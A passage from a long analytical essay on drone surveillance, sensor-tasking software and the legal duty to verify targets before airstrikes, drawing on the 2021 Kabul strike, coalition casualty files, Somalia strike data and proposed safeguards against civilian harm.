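The intelligence about the compound seems to have been good, since militants fired rockets at the airport from there less than a day later. The mistake was to suspect a car because it had stopped briefly at the compound. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reached a similar conclusion and considered the "interpretation" of the intelligence flawed.

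Said led the independent investigation and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Department of the Air Force's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". According to the summary, the team based its assessment mainly on its interpretation of intelligence and of the car's movements over eight hours.

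The New York Times later obtained pages from another military investigation that show this bias in more detail. One official told investigators that Ahmadi had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this contributed to the decision to strike. People also load containers of water carefully. Around the time the men were unloading bags and jugs that morning, US forces received a report that a militant leader was dropping off supplies. Someone who already suspected the car could easily take the report as confirmation.

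A hypothetical calculation shows how such readings add up. Suppose the team starts by thinking it 10% likely that the car is part of a plot. If it then observes six events and treats each as twice as likely for an attacker as for anyone else, its estimate rises to 88%. But if an aid worker would do all six things just as often as an attacker, the correct estimate is still 10%, and the team would have mistaken repeated use of the same assumption for six checks of its suspicion.

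In defending the team, McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, since they had followed the car for eight hours and compared what they saw with other intelligence. But he also said they had no time to develop a "pattern of life", meaning a record of someone's routine. Without that record, the eight hours were of little use, because they covered one working day and only other days could have shown that Ahmadi's loading and stops were normal for him.

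The team might have learned more by finding out who used the building where the men stopped at 9:35 than by watching several more hours of video. McKenzie said that the team "now" knew of the aid office there, which suggests that it did not know at the time.

Following the Corolla also used up surveillance capacity. McKenzie said his forces tracked many other people that day, but none as closely, because resources were limited. The team gave up some chance of seeing the preparations for the rockets when it followed Ahmadi instead of keeping a drone over the first compound, though nobody has shown that a drone there would have revealed them.

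### Two minutes over the courtyard

Drones maintained custody of the intended car through a crowded city and never confused it with another, so a tasking system scored on custody would have received a perfect score.

However, after tracking the car for eight hours, the team still knew very little about the place where the missile would land. On McKenzie's timeline, the car entered the courtyard at 4:51 and the missile hit it at 4:53. The team reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike*, the strike team's commander was convinced that Ahmadi was alone, but members of Ahmadi's family had run out to greet him.

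Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said's review found evidence in the footage of children at the site two minutes before the launch. When the team reviewed its video again after reports of civilian deaths, it saw a few partly obscured figures moving in the compound. Trees and an overhanging roof had limited the view, according to the investigation pages that Airwars examined.

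The team saw the courtyard for only two minutes, partly through trees, so a statement such as "eight hours of surveillance, no civilians seen" could have been accurate and still misled an approver, as with the four blank drone passes in the earlier example.

People chose the car, and Said mentions no software in his summary. But a program that used the team's suspicion as a priority weight would also have favored continuing to track the Corolla. It might have done better if someone had also set it to check each stopping place for civilians.

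### What the casualty files add

The Kabul pages are part of a collection of more than a thousand internal US assessments of possible civilian harm, which The New York Times began publishing in 2021. The assessments come mostly from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Most are short reviews, but more than a dozen are full investigations. Airwars picked out cases that resemble the Kabul strike.

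A strike in Raqqa, Syria, on 7 December 2016 is the clearest evidence that long surveillance is not enough to prevent mistakes. It killed at least seven civilians after coalition forces had watched the building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. Watching for another six hours through the same camera might well have led to the same error.

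In the video of a November 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, staff saw a person dragging "an unknown heavy object". When reviewers later played the video on a 62-inch high-definition television, they could see that the object was a smaller person. The strike had killed a child. The recording already contained the evidence, so staff needed only a better screen or more time with the image, and a tasking system controls neither.

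The military ordered a strike on 11 May 2017 because of a vehicle's speed. Officials who reviewed footage from after the strike quickly identified the dead as children, which helped to establish the mistake.

Footage can also mislead reviewers who later use it to conclude that no civilians were present. If a family steps outside for five minutes once an hour, a one-minute clip that starts at a random time has a 10% chance of showing them, and a ten-minute clip has a 25% chance. If the family stays indoors, neither clip will show them. A clip recorded after the blast may also miss bodies covered by rubble.

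Airwars chose these excerpts because they resemble the Kabul case, so they illustrate kinds of error but not how common each kind is. Casualty totals also vary widely by source. Airwars estimates that the US-led coalition killed at least 8,198 civilians in the campaign, while the coalition had admitted to 1,437 casualties by June 2023. Many of the cases it admitted began with a referral from Airwars.

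### Somalia before and after Maven

A comparison over time might show whether AI changes the number of mistakes, even if single cases cannot. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The counts come from Airwars and are summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from the other figures.

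| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

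The share of harmful strikes rose from about 9 of 64 before to at least 31 of 153 after, but this increase could be due to chance. If the true risk had stayed the same and strikes were independent, an increase of roughly this size would occur more than 10% of the time.

Policy changed at about the same time, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let less senior commanders approve strikes and relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

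Adjusting for the number of strikes would not isolate Maven's effect either. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets, so it may have led to some of the extra strikes. It may also have prevented some errors while looser rules caused more. The figures are consistent with either explanation, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software.

Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, but the Somalia data do not establish that Maven increased harm. They also do not support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The data concern software that searched drone footage, so they provide little evidence about the effects of automated tasking.

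Official counts would give a very different comparison. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. According to internal documents, in the first half of 2019 alone the command tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

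Repeating the comparison for current software would be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but last year stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

A stronger study would include a country where the rules loosened but Maven was not introduced. If harm per strike rose as much there as in the country with Maven, the rules would be the more likely cause. A military record of which strikes used the software, and what it contributed to each, would be better still.

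### Why investigations cannot give an error rate

Investigations into civilian harm usually begin because someone has reported it. Airwars gives the example of a May 2023 strike in Syria that US forces said had targeted a senior al-Qaeda figure. Rescuers reported the death of Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, and the military opened an inquiry as doubts grew about who he was. The strike might still be counted as a success if rescuers had not come and reported his death.

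Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and misidentifies the people it hits in 50 of them. Outsiders report ten of these, and the military accepts six. The official error rate is 0.6%, but the true rate is 5%. Reading the six files more carefully would not reveal the other 44. The missing cases leave no record to count, as with launchers in areas that no drone surveyed.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Reporters were near the site of the Kabul strike, and the Barisha strike was part of a famous raid. A mistaken strike in a remote district may leave no surviving witness with a phone. Even in Barisha, where there was a survivor, photographs and years of press attention, the military rejected the claim.

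Case files also lack a comparison group, because investigators seldom examine correct strikes in the same detail. Suppose they find that the first suspicion shaped the later surveillance in eight of ten mistaken strikes. If the same was true of eight in ten correct strikes, the finding would not show what caused the mistakes or help anyone predict which strikes will go wrong.

Said repeatedly advised against drawing conclusions about the whole drone programme from Kabul, which he called a "very unique" strike under unusual pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says the strike raised profound questions about the programme's basic methods. Said was right that one strike cannot show how often such errors occur, but the error was not unique, since troops in Raqqa and Ramadi also misread what they saw on video.

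Investigations are much better at showing how a particular mistake happened than how often such mistakes happen. Said could question the people who had followed the Corolla and compare the footage with what they believed at the time. A casualty total would not have shown that they took careful loading as a sign of explosives. To estimate how often such mistakes happen, investigators would need to examine a random sample of all strikes, including those that drew no complaint, and talk to people who knew the dead.

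## What the law requires an attacker to find out

Whether a strike that kills civilians by mistake is unlawful depends largely on what the attacker did beforehand to find out who or what was there. The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Under paragraph 2(a)(i), those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and not civilian.

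When Britain ratified the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that this is the generally accepted meaning.

Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads the duty as requiring a force to systematically use the most effective means of reconnaissance reasonably available to it, though it need not own sophisticated sensors. Quéguiner was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. On this reading, if there is doubt about a target, the force must also get more information before attacking. If time has passed since planning, it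 must check that the target's use hasn't changed.

The United States is not one of the Protocol's 174 member states. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) both treat the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also recognizes a legal duty to verify, though it requires "feasible precautions" where the Protocol requires everything feasible. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), two members of Congress complained that leaving out "all" before "feasible precautions" dangerously lowers the standard.

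The 2015 edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual said that the law does not presume people and objects to be civilian in case of doubt. Since 2023, the manual has told commanders to presume that they are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, though some lawyers still dispute that customary international law requires this. The United States therefore disagrees with the parties to Additional Protocol I mostly about how much checking the law requires.

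### Two meanings of "available"

Courts and military lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what came out later. An early example is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark during the Second World War. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation because he had believed, perhaps wrongly, that military necessity required it.

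Under the US manual, a commander needs an honest and genuine belief that the target is military. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but rules out mere speculation. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

The harm from a mistake also counts in the decision-value score described earlier, but not in information gain. A system that ranks looks by information gain can therefore put last the look that a lawyer would later say was needed.

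The main difficulty is whether "available" information means only what is in the file or also what staff could have obtained with reasonable effort. Suppose a target package contains four night passes over a building that show no sign of civilians, and a drone that could have flown over at noon was doing something else. An approver who honestly concludes that the building is military may have acted reasonably under the narrow meaning, but under the wider one the information from a noon pass was also available, and somebody should have ordered that pass.

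Under the narrow meaning, a force would benefit from searching badly, because its commanders could not be accused of ignoring evidence that nobody collected. Boothby prefers "reasonably available", and would have the decision-maker consider all relevant information that meets that standard before choosing what to rely on. The US manual also makes a commander's belief subject to the separate duty to verify. Just Security concludes that failing to check the current status of the school in Minab would itself be a violation, even if everyone involved sincerely believed that it was a naval building.

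That still doesn't settle who has to find out. An approver may have read the whole file carefully, and the collection manager may have followed headquarters' priorities.

### The Belgrade embassy and the duty to search properly

On one reading, the force as a whole must gather information competently. In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on whether to investigate NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year. It described the duty to verify as "high but not absolute". It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify them.

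The committee applied this to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people and injured about 15. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. To find its street address, US staff used two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the agency's building or the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer then estimated the position using land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate position, and mistakenly identified the embassy as the agency's headquarters.

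Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, presented the official American explanation to the Chinese government. He admitted that the method of locating the building was flawed, that no military or intelligence database used to check targets had the embassy in the right place, and that the reviews had caught neither error. The ICTY committee called the database reviews circular because reviewers had checked the coordinates against the target's data sheet and an analyst's database entry, which contained the same mistake. Late in the process, an intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one, but the concern did not reach senior managers in time.

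More pictures of the roof might not have helped, because the error was in identifying the building. Someone who knew the neighbourhood could have corrected it, but Pickering acknowledged that nobody who might have known was consulted. A duty to gather information properly therefore includes consulting people who know the area, as well as sending more drones.

The committee nevertheless recommended no investigation. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The committee had also said that commanders must set up an effective system. The two positions are consistent only because it was advising on crimes, which in its view required intention or recklessness. A state can break its duty to verify without any individual committing a crime. In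 this case the United States apologised and agreed to pay $32.5 million to China and the victims' families, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

The report is influential, but it is not a court judgment. The committee worked mainly from public documents and spoke to nobody who had directed or carried out the bombing, and NATO gave only general replies to its specific questions.

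It also proposed a test that is doubtful when the evidence has been selected. It wrote that if precautions have worked in "a very high percentage of cases", a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 buildings, of which 980 are still in military use and 20 have passed to civilians. If staff never check for a change of use, they are right about 98% of the buildings but wrong about all 20 for which the check mattered. A tasking system that consistently skips such checks would produce this pattern.

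### Scarcity, urgency and who chose the pace

A second answer starts from the fact that any search has limits. The ICTY committee accepted that commanders and aircrews need some discretion over which resources to use and how. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

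This argument is serious because soldiers under fire cannot wait for a satellite, and a drone diverted to look for a clinic may lose track of a launcher that is about to fire on a town. No army could follow a rule that demanded every conceivable check. Quéguiner accepts faster procedures for targets that appear suddenly, provided they still allow practical precautions.

Lack of time is a much weaker argument in a planned attack on a fixed building, because the attacker chooses when to strike. The US manual's examples of feasible precautions include gathering more information with surveillance platforms and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. Just Security concludes that feasibility requires target data to be at least reasonably current, and that using years-old data on a fixed site that anyone could photograph is hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions.

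Better software might raise the legal standard. According to another post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. If a tasking system can find a free sensor in seconds, the law may come to require a check that was once impractical.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that practice will go the other way. They argue that AI systems speed up decisions, multiply the number of targets and encourage people to rely on the software instead of their own judgment. This removes what they call "friction", the pauses in which someone might doubt, check or consult a lawyer. If everyone works at the faster pace, it may become the baseline for what counts as reasonable, and a commander who spends half an hour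 on one target will look slow instead of careful.

They cite reports that about 5,000 targets were struck in 96 hours early in the Iran war, an average of one every 69 seconds, and that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that hourly rate, 100 approvers working without breaks would each have six minutes per target.

Their point about shifting standards is a prediction, and they cite no ruling in which a court accepted speed of this kind as an excuse. They also don't separate what the software did from what commanders chose to do with it. But they are right that the law's flexible wording gives little protection if the people applying it accept the current pace as normal. In *Deciding under algorithms*, on the ICRC's law blog, Geairon (2026) makes the related argument that decision-support software doesn't change the legal rules but does change what commanders can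 foresee, partly because of gaps in its data.

### Whether the approver must ask how the file was built

The third answer puts more of the burden on the person who approves. Quéguiner holds intelligence services responsible for unreliable information, and those who plan and decide responsible for wrong decisions they make on reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Nobody expects them to know the target personally. Under this division, an approver could trust a file that appears sound.

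The duty to seek more information begins with doubt, but a gap in the evidence doesn't cause doubt if the approver can't see it. An approver with six clear images of soldiers and no collection record may feel no doubt. Britain sets a higher threshold for the presumption of civilian status, which it applies only when doubt is substantial.

Just Security argues that targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share responsibility with the agency that supplied the data. It also concedes that a lawyer who reviewed the Minab strike using the same old data would not have found the error. Someone therefore has to ask when a sensor last observed the building and whether anyone looked for civilian use.

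Boothby offers a way to turn that question into a legal duty, though he was writing about something else. The US manual describes measures against cognitive bias, such as training or having colleagues argue the opposite case, as going beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees, arguing that if a force knows that a bias leads people to misidentify targets and that certain measures reduce it, those measures are feasible precautions and the law requires them.

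The same reasoning could apply to selection neglect, which a short hint reduced in Enke's experiment. Adding a similar hint to a target package would take almost no effort. Without tests on officers, this argument is only suggestive. If such tests found a comparable effect, it would be hard to explain how omitting the hint was consistent with doing everything feasible.

An approver can't audit every look behind every target, so how much the approver asks should depend on warning signs such as undated images, a long interval since the last look, or a file with nothing on civilian use. If CNN's account of Minab is correct, the alerts there were such a sign.

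### Are the priority weights part of planning an attack?

Article 57(2) binds people who plan or decide on an attack. It is unsettled whether that includes someone who sets a tasking system's priority weights, perhaps months before the attack.

The best argument that it does comes from Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets the software uses, and can flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo argues that if planners gave such a platform outdated data, their failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Her argument concerns which existing data the software uses, while weights affect which data sensors collect, but the approver may be equally misinformed in both cases.

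Boothby's "provisional view" is that the duty of good faith extends back to those who procure, test, develop and install automated systems. He had in mind automatic responses to very fast threats such as hypersonic missiles, but a surveillance schedule seldom has to work that quickly.

On the other hand, a weight may influence thousands of sensor looks without being tied to any particular attack. If setting a weight always counted as planning an attack, buying a satellite or deciding which valley gets a drone would count too. That would leave very little of the discretion over resources that the ICTY committee recognised.

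*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) splits the use of targeting software into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. It considers the duty to verify at each stage. Weights can be sorted similarly, by how close they are to a strike.

An officer who keeps a low weight on a building after planners have nominated it as a target is deciding how thoroughly to verify the target of a specific attack, and it would be artificial not to call that planning. The nomination creates the duty to verify under Article 57(2). A force can leave a building unobserved for a year without breaching that article if it never attacks the building. After the nomination, a system that still ranks the building last is affecting how thoroughly the target is verified, as well as allocating scarce sensors.

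Paragraph 1 of Article 57 applies better to a headquarters that sets general weights for a whole theatre. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol defines these as any movements, manoeuvres or other activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat", and directing sensors to find targets seems to fit. Many lawyers treat the paragraph as aspirational, but Quéguiner argues that it can create concrete obligations by itself. A headquarters that gave no weight to civilian use, knowing that the same system produced its target lists, would struggle to show that it had taken constant care or that it had the effective intelligence system the ICTY committee described.

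Both paragraphs apply to a force that accepts the software's default weights without looking at them, but probably not to an engineer at a company that ships it with poor defaults, unless Boothby's provisional view prevails.

### A breach without a culprit

Even a clear breach of the duty to verify is seldom a crime. Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, which the United States has not joined, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. By that standard, according to Just Security, a mistake based on old data falls well short of a war crime if nobody knew about the school. Human Rights Watch and the ICTY committee would also treat recklessness as enough for a war crime.

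Bo agrees that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime by itself, but says that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She finds the failures at Minab so apparent that it would be hard to deny that there was either intent or recklessness. That is arguable for recklessness but seems too strong for intent, since people can overlook something obvious without wishing to hit it.

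Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who says that target records were supposed to be revalidated every three to five years, that this often didn't happen, and that superiors accepted it. If so, they argue, the authorities may have known, or should have known, that old records could lead to strikes on civilians. But a commander did not necessarily know what an agency's analysts knew. This gap in knowledge protects those who approve strikes, and a tasking system widens it, because the choice not to look may be divided among a weight, a default setting and a schedule that nobody read.

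Just Security suggests a less serious charge under US military law, dereliction of duty, which requires proof only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The charge could apply to an officer who ignored an overdue check. It doesn't apply to civilians, so it wouldn't cover a contractor or civilian analyst who set the weights.

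### What the ICRC and governments have said

The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that decision-support software may help reduce civilian harm if well designed and properly used, but that it must support human decisions, not hinder or replace them. By June 2026 the ICRC was more pessimistic. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) warns that new military technologies, including AI, often increase risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer. In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council that November, Spoljaric (2026) opposed any technology that puts the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

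"Hinder" is the most useful word here for sensor tasking because it could apply to software that leaves every decision to a person but withholds information the person needs.

Governments have not agreed on anything so specific. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) summarises what states see as the opportunities and challenges. The summary is expressly without prejudice to their individual positions, so it is not an agreed reading of the law. On 20 November 2026 the ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

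The United States has moved away from some of the safeguards that made verification work. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that the defence secretary replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the teams that advised on civilians near targets. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation in September when a group it had co-founded on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. Neither step changes the duty to verify, but both leave fewer people responsible for checking that it is met.

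A treaty on autonomous weapons might not help with sensor tasking. If it covered only weapons that select and attack targets on their own, a force could comply fully while software decided where to point every sensor and a person approved every strike.

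## Proposals for showing approvers the gaps, and the evidence for them

An existing US policy could help approvers learn more about what their evidence leaves out. In August 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, the Department of Defense published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), better known as Instruction 3000.17, then turned much of the plan into standing policy.

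The instruction requires the department to collect information on where civilians live and what civilian buildings are used for. Commands must set criteria for identifying targets, including how sure staff must be of a target's location and function. They must also work to prevent misidentification, for example by using a red team, a group assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The instruction presents these requirements as policy that may go beyond what international law requires. Its rules on targeting do not mention the collection record, detection rates or a maximum age for imagery.

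### The policy's status in 2026

The instruction still appears to be formally in force. The Department of War's June directive, *DTM-26-001* (2026), lists it among its references. According to the Pentagon's inspector general (Department of Defense OIG, 2026), the Army proposed scrapping the instruction in February 2025, and the defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026. A review of the policy is due to finish by 31 December. Federal law would still require a policy on civilian casualties if the instruction were scrapped.

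Most of the organisation behind it has gone. In February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives, but by the end of that September it had fully met none. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. It also reports that staff at Central Command fell from 16 to one, whereas Torpey gave a fall from ten to one. Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

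In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed a programme with 70 full-time staff, which was still a proposal in late August. Twenty-five senators wrote to the defence secretary about Minab in July. They demanded a plan of specific corrective actions but left the department to choose the actions (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### A record of looks, and what each could have detected

The argument for including the collection record in the target package rests more on the statistics of missing data than on any official proposal. The nearest precedent is the timeline of completed and missed observations that telescope operators sketched for MACHINA's developers.

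The record should include requests that headquarters refused or that expired. If staff asked for eight images of a building and the package contains two, the approver should want to know what the other six were for. The record shows the approver that evidence is missing but does not supply it.

Software can easily log sensor observations, but combining logs from many organisations is harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to their proposed planning tools was getting data out of individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The Pentagon had a similar problem with its database of civilian-harm reports, which was still unusable in user testing. The Army then stopped funding it. That database recorded harm after strikes, but a shared record of sensor collection would also need many offices to enter data in one format.

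Stating the detection rate beside every report of "nothing seen" would show approvers how little some of those reports prove. Wreck searchers already do this, as Stone and colleagues did in the search for Flight 447. The closest US policy has come is an order to standardise the words that staff use for levels of certainty. The Department of Defense OIG found that the Joint Staff had put standard terms into doctrine, which is only advice, and had not standardised how much confidence an approver needs before treating a target as identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required it to standardise that level of confidence. The OIG returned to the subject in a classified advisory from February 2026, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*.

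Standard terms for confidence would help, but "high confidence" could still rest on four night passes that would usually miss a family. Tests have to establish how often a pass detects people who are present, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. A force could fly 100 passes over buildings where it knows people are present. If 30 passes detected someone, the detection rate would be about 30%, give or take nine percentage points. Staff would need separate tests for night, bad weather and different kinds of building.

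### Age limits and public maps

If CNN's account of Minab is right, a warning about old intelligence was not enough to make commanders check it. A stronger safeguard would block approval until someone rechecked the target.

The limit would use more sensor capacity the shorter it is and the more sites it covers. In a hypothetical theatre with 1,000 sites and enough sensors for 400 looks a day, keeping every site within a 30-day limit would take at least 33 looks a day, or 8% of the total. A seven-day limit would take at least 143, or 36%. Applying the limit only to sites that planners have nominated for a strike would take far fewer.

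The time limit should run from the last time someone checked what the building was used for. If it ran from the latest image, a new image of the whole compound at Minab might have reset it without anyone noticing the school. The block would also need an exception for troops under fire. Because a block that any approver can click past is only another warning, the exception should require a senior officer to sign a written reason.

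After Minab, some targeting experts proposed an automatic map check to address cases where findings exist but never reach the approver. A map entry can sometimes supply the missing information as well as show that it is missing. The Decoder reports that at least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. Linking them could do the same for secret findings.

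No published trial shows how many errors a map check would catch. Suppose five of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites and the map shows three of them. If the check also wrongly flags 2% of the other 995, staff get about 23 flags. They could review them all in under four hours if each took ten minutes.

The check would miss an unregistered clinic, and an enemy could add a false school to a public map. A flag should therefore prompt a review, not automatically remove the target. Staff would also want to search a stored copy of the map, since a burst of online searches for particular places might reveal the target list. The reviews would also need people to do them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

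### Looks that could rule a target out

Apart from the age limit, the safeguards described so far add little sensor time. Another option is to reserve some sensor looks for evidence that a target is civilian. US policy gives this some support, since the instruction calls for collecting information on civilians. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the 2022 strategy also called for mapping where civilians are in real time.

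Suppose planners in the theatre above nominate 30 sites a day. Reserving one look at each would use 30 of the 400 looks, or 7.5%. Staff would choose the hour and sensor to test the civilian explanation for the site, such as midday if patients might be visiting a clinic. This would fill a gap in the evidence before the package reaches the approver, and it would direct the looks to sites where a mistake would soon matter.

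A single look may still prove little, as with the drone passes that found nothing in the earlier examples. Reserved looks therefore work best for lasting signs, such as a playground or an ambulance bay, or when staff can schedule several at different hours. So far, only calculations support using them.

### Random looks

Reserving sensor looks for nominated targets does not help with places that are no longer on anyone's list, but random looks do. The correction for runaway feedback by Ensign and colleagues also depends on at least a few visits to every place.

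With 1,000 sites and 400 looks a day, reserving 5% for random looks provides 20 a day, so each site gets one every 50 days on average. These would replace the 20 lowest-ranked looks, so the schedule would lose less than 5% of its value as measured by the ranking. The actual loss could be larger if the random sites are far apart and drones spend longer flying between them.

An average of 50 days between random looks leaves some long gaps. If software draws 20 sites afresh each day, about 36% of sites get no random look in a given 50-day period. If it instead works through a shuffled list, every site gets one look per cycle and none waits more than 99 days. But once a site had been looked at, an enemy who knew when the cycle began would know that the site was safe from further random looks until the next cycle.

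Random looks would reveal lasting changes such as a new wall or playground. If a fresh 2% of sites is drawn each day, the chance of photographing a new playground at least once is about 45% in its first 30 days and 87% in its first 100. Random looks would not show who is inside at the hour of a strike, because most sites would not get one that day and a family could arrive an hour after it.

Random looks would also let a headquarters estimate its own error rate. Suppose the database labels all 1,000 sites as military, and six of the 200 random looks over ten days show a site in civilian use. The rate of visible errors would then be about 3%, and probably between 1% and 6%. Ranked looks cannot give this figure. Analysts would have to examine the random images and add their findings to the target record. At ten minutes per image, the examination would take more than three hours a day.

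### A team that argues the target is civilian

Red teams are the safeguard with the most official support. The Army reopened a school for them in 2023 with a course of just under six weeks, and Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training against cognitive bias. The Army has since stopped paying for red-team instructors. Defense One reports that civilian-protection staff sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, but does not say how often they changed a decision.

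A red team can reveal a gap by naming an explanation that staff left off their list. But it needs the collection record and access to other databases, or it will be working from the same old data as everyone else. It should also be able to request new sensor collection, because otherwise it can raise an objection but can't get the evidence to test it.

The best evidence for the wider programme is the opinion of the commanders who used it. When the defence secretary offered them three ways to cut it in early 2025, nine chose the mildest and two refused all three. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". The commanders had little obvious reason to defend a programme that slowed their strikes. The Army's civilian leadership, however, called the programme redundant.

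In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to evaluate the plan's effect. The Pentagon did not agree, though setting them might have produced stronger evidence. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but nobody can check that against data.

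The centre cost $7 million a year, and civilian-protection work across all commands was estimated at about $80 million before the cuts. Staff time is the tighter limit. Central Command said it needed at least nine people. Nine people working eight hours each could spend about four minutes on each of 1,000 targets, or almost an hour and a half on each of 50. A red team would therefore have to choose which targets to review, perhaps starting with map flags and buildings that no sensor had observed by day.

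### Letting the approver order another look

A safeguard that reveals a gap is more useful if the approver can do something about it. A headquarters could give approvers a small daily allowance of sensor looks that nobody else can refuse, which would avoid the delay of requesting another unit's sensors. Ten looks would be 2.5% of the total in the example theatre. They would displace other looks, and a strike might have to wait.

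Neither the Kabul strike nor the Minab strike seems to have gone wrong for lack of authority. An allowance would help most when an approver has a specific question and the only suitable sensor belongs to someone else.

The looks in the table assume the theatre described above, with 30 nominations a day.

| Safeguard | Effect on a gap | Best evidence so far | Looks a day, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
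| Collection record | Shows it | Telescope operators asked for something similar | None |
| Detection rates | Shows it | Use in wreck searches | None, after testing |
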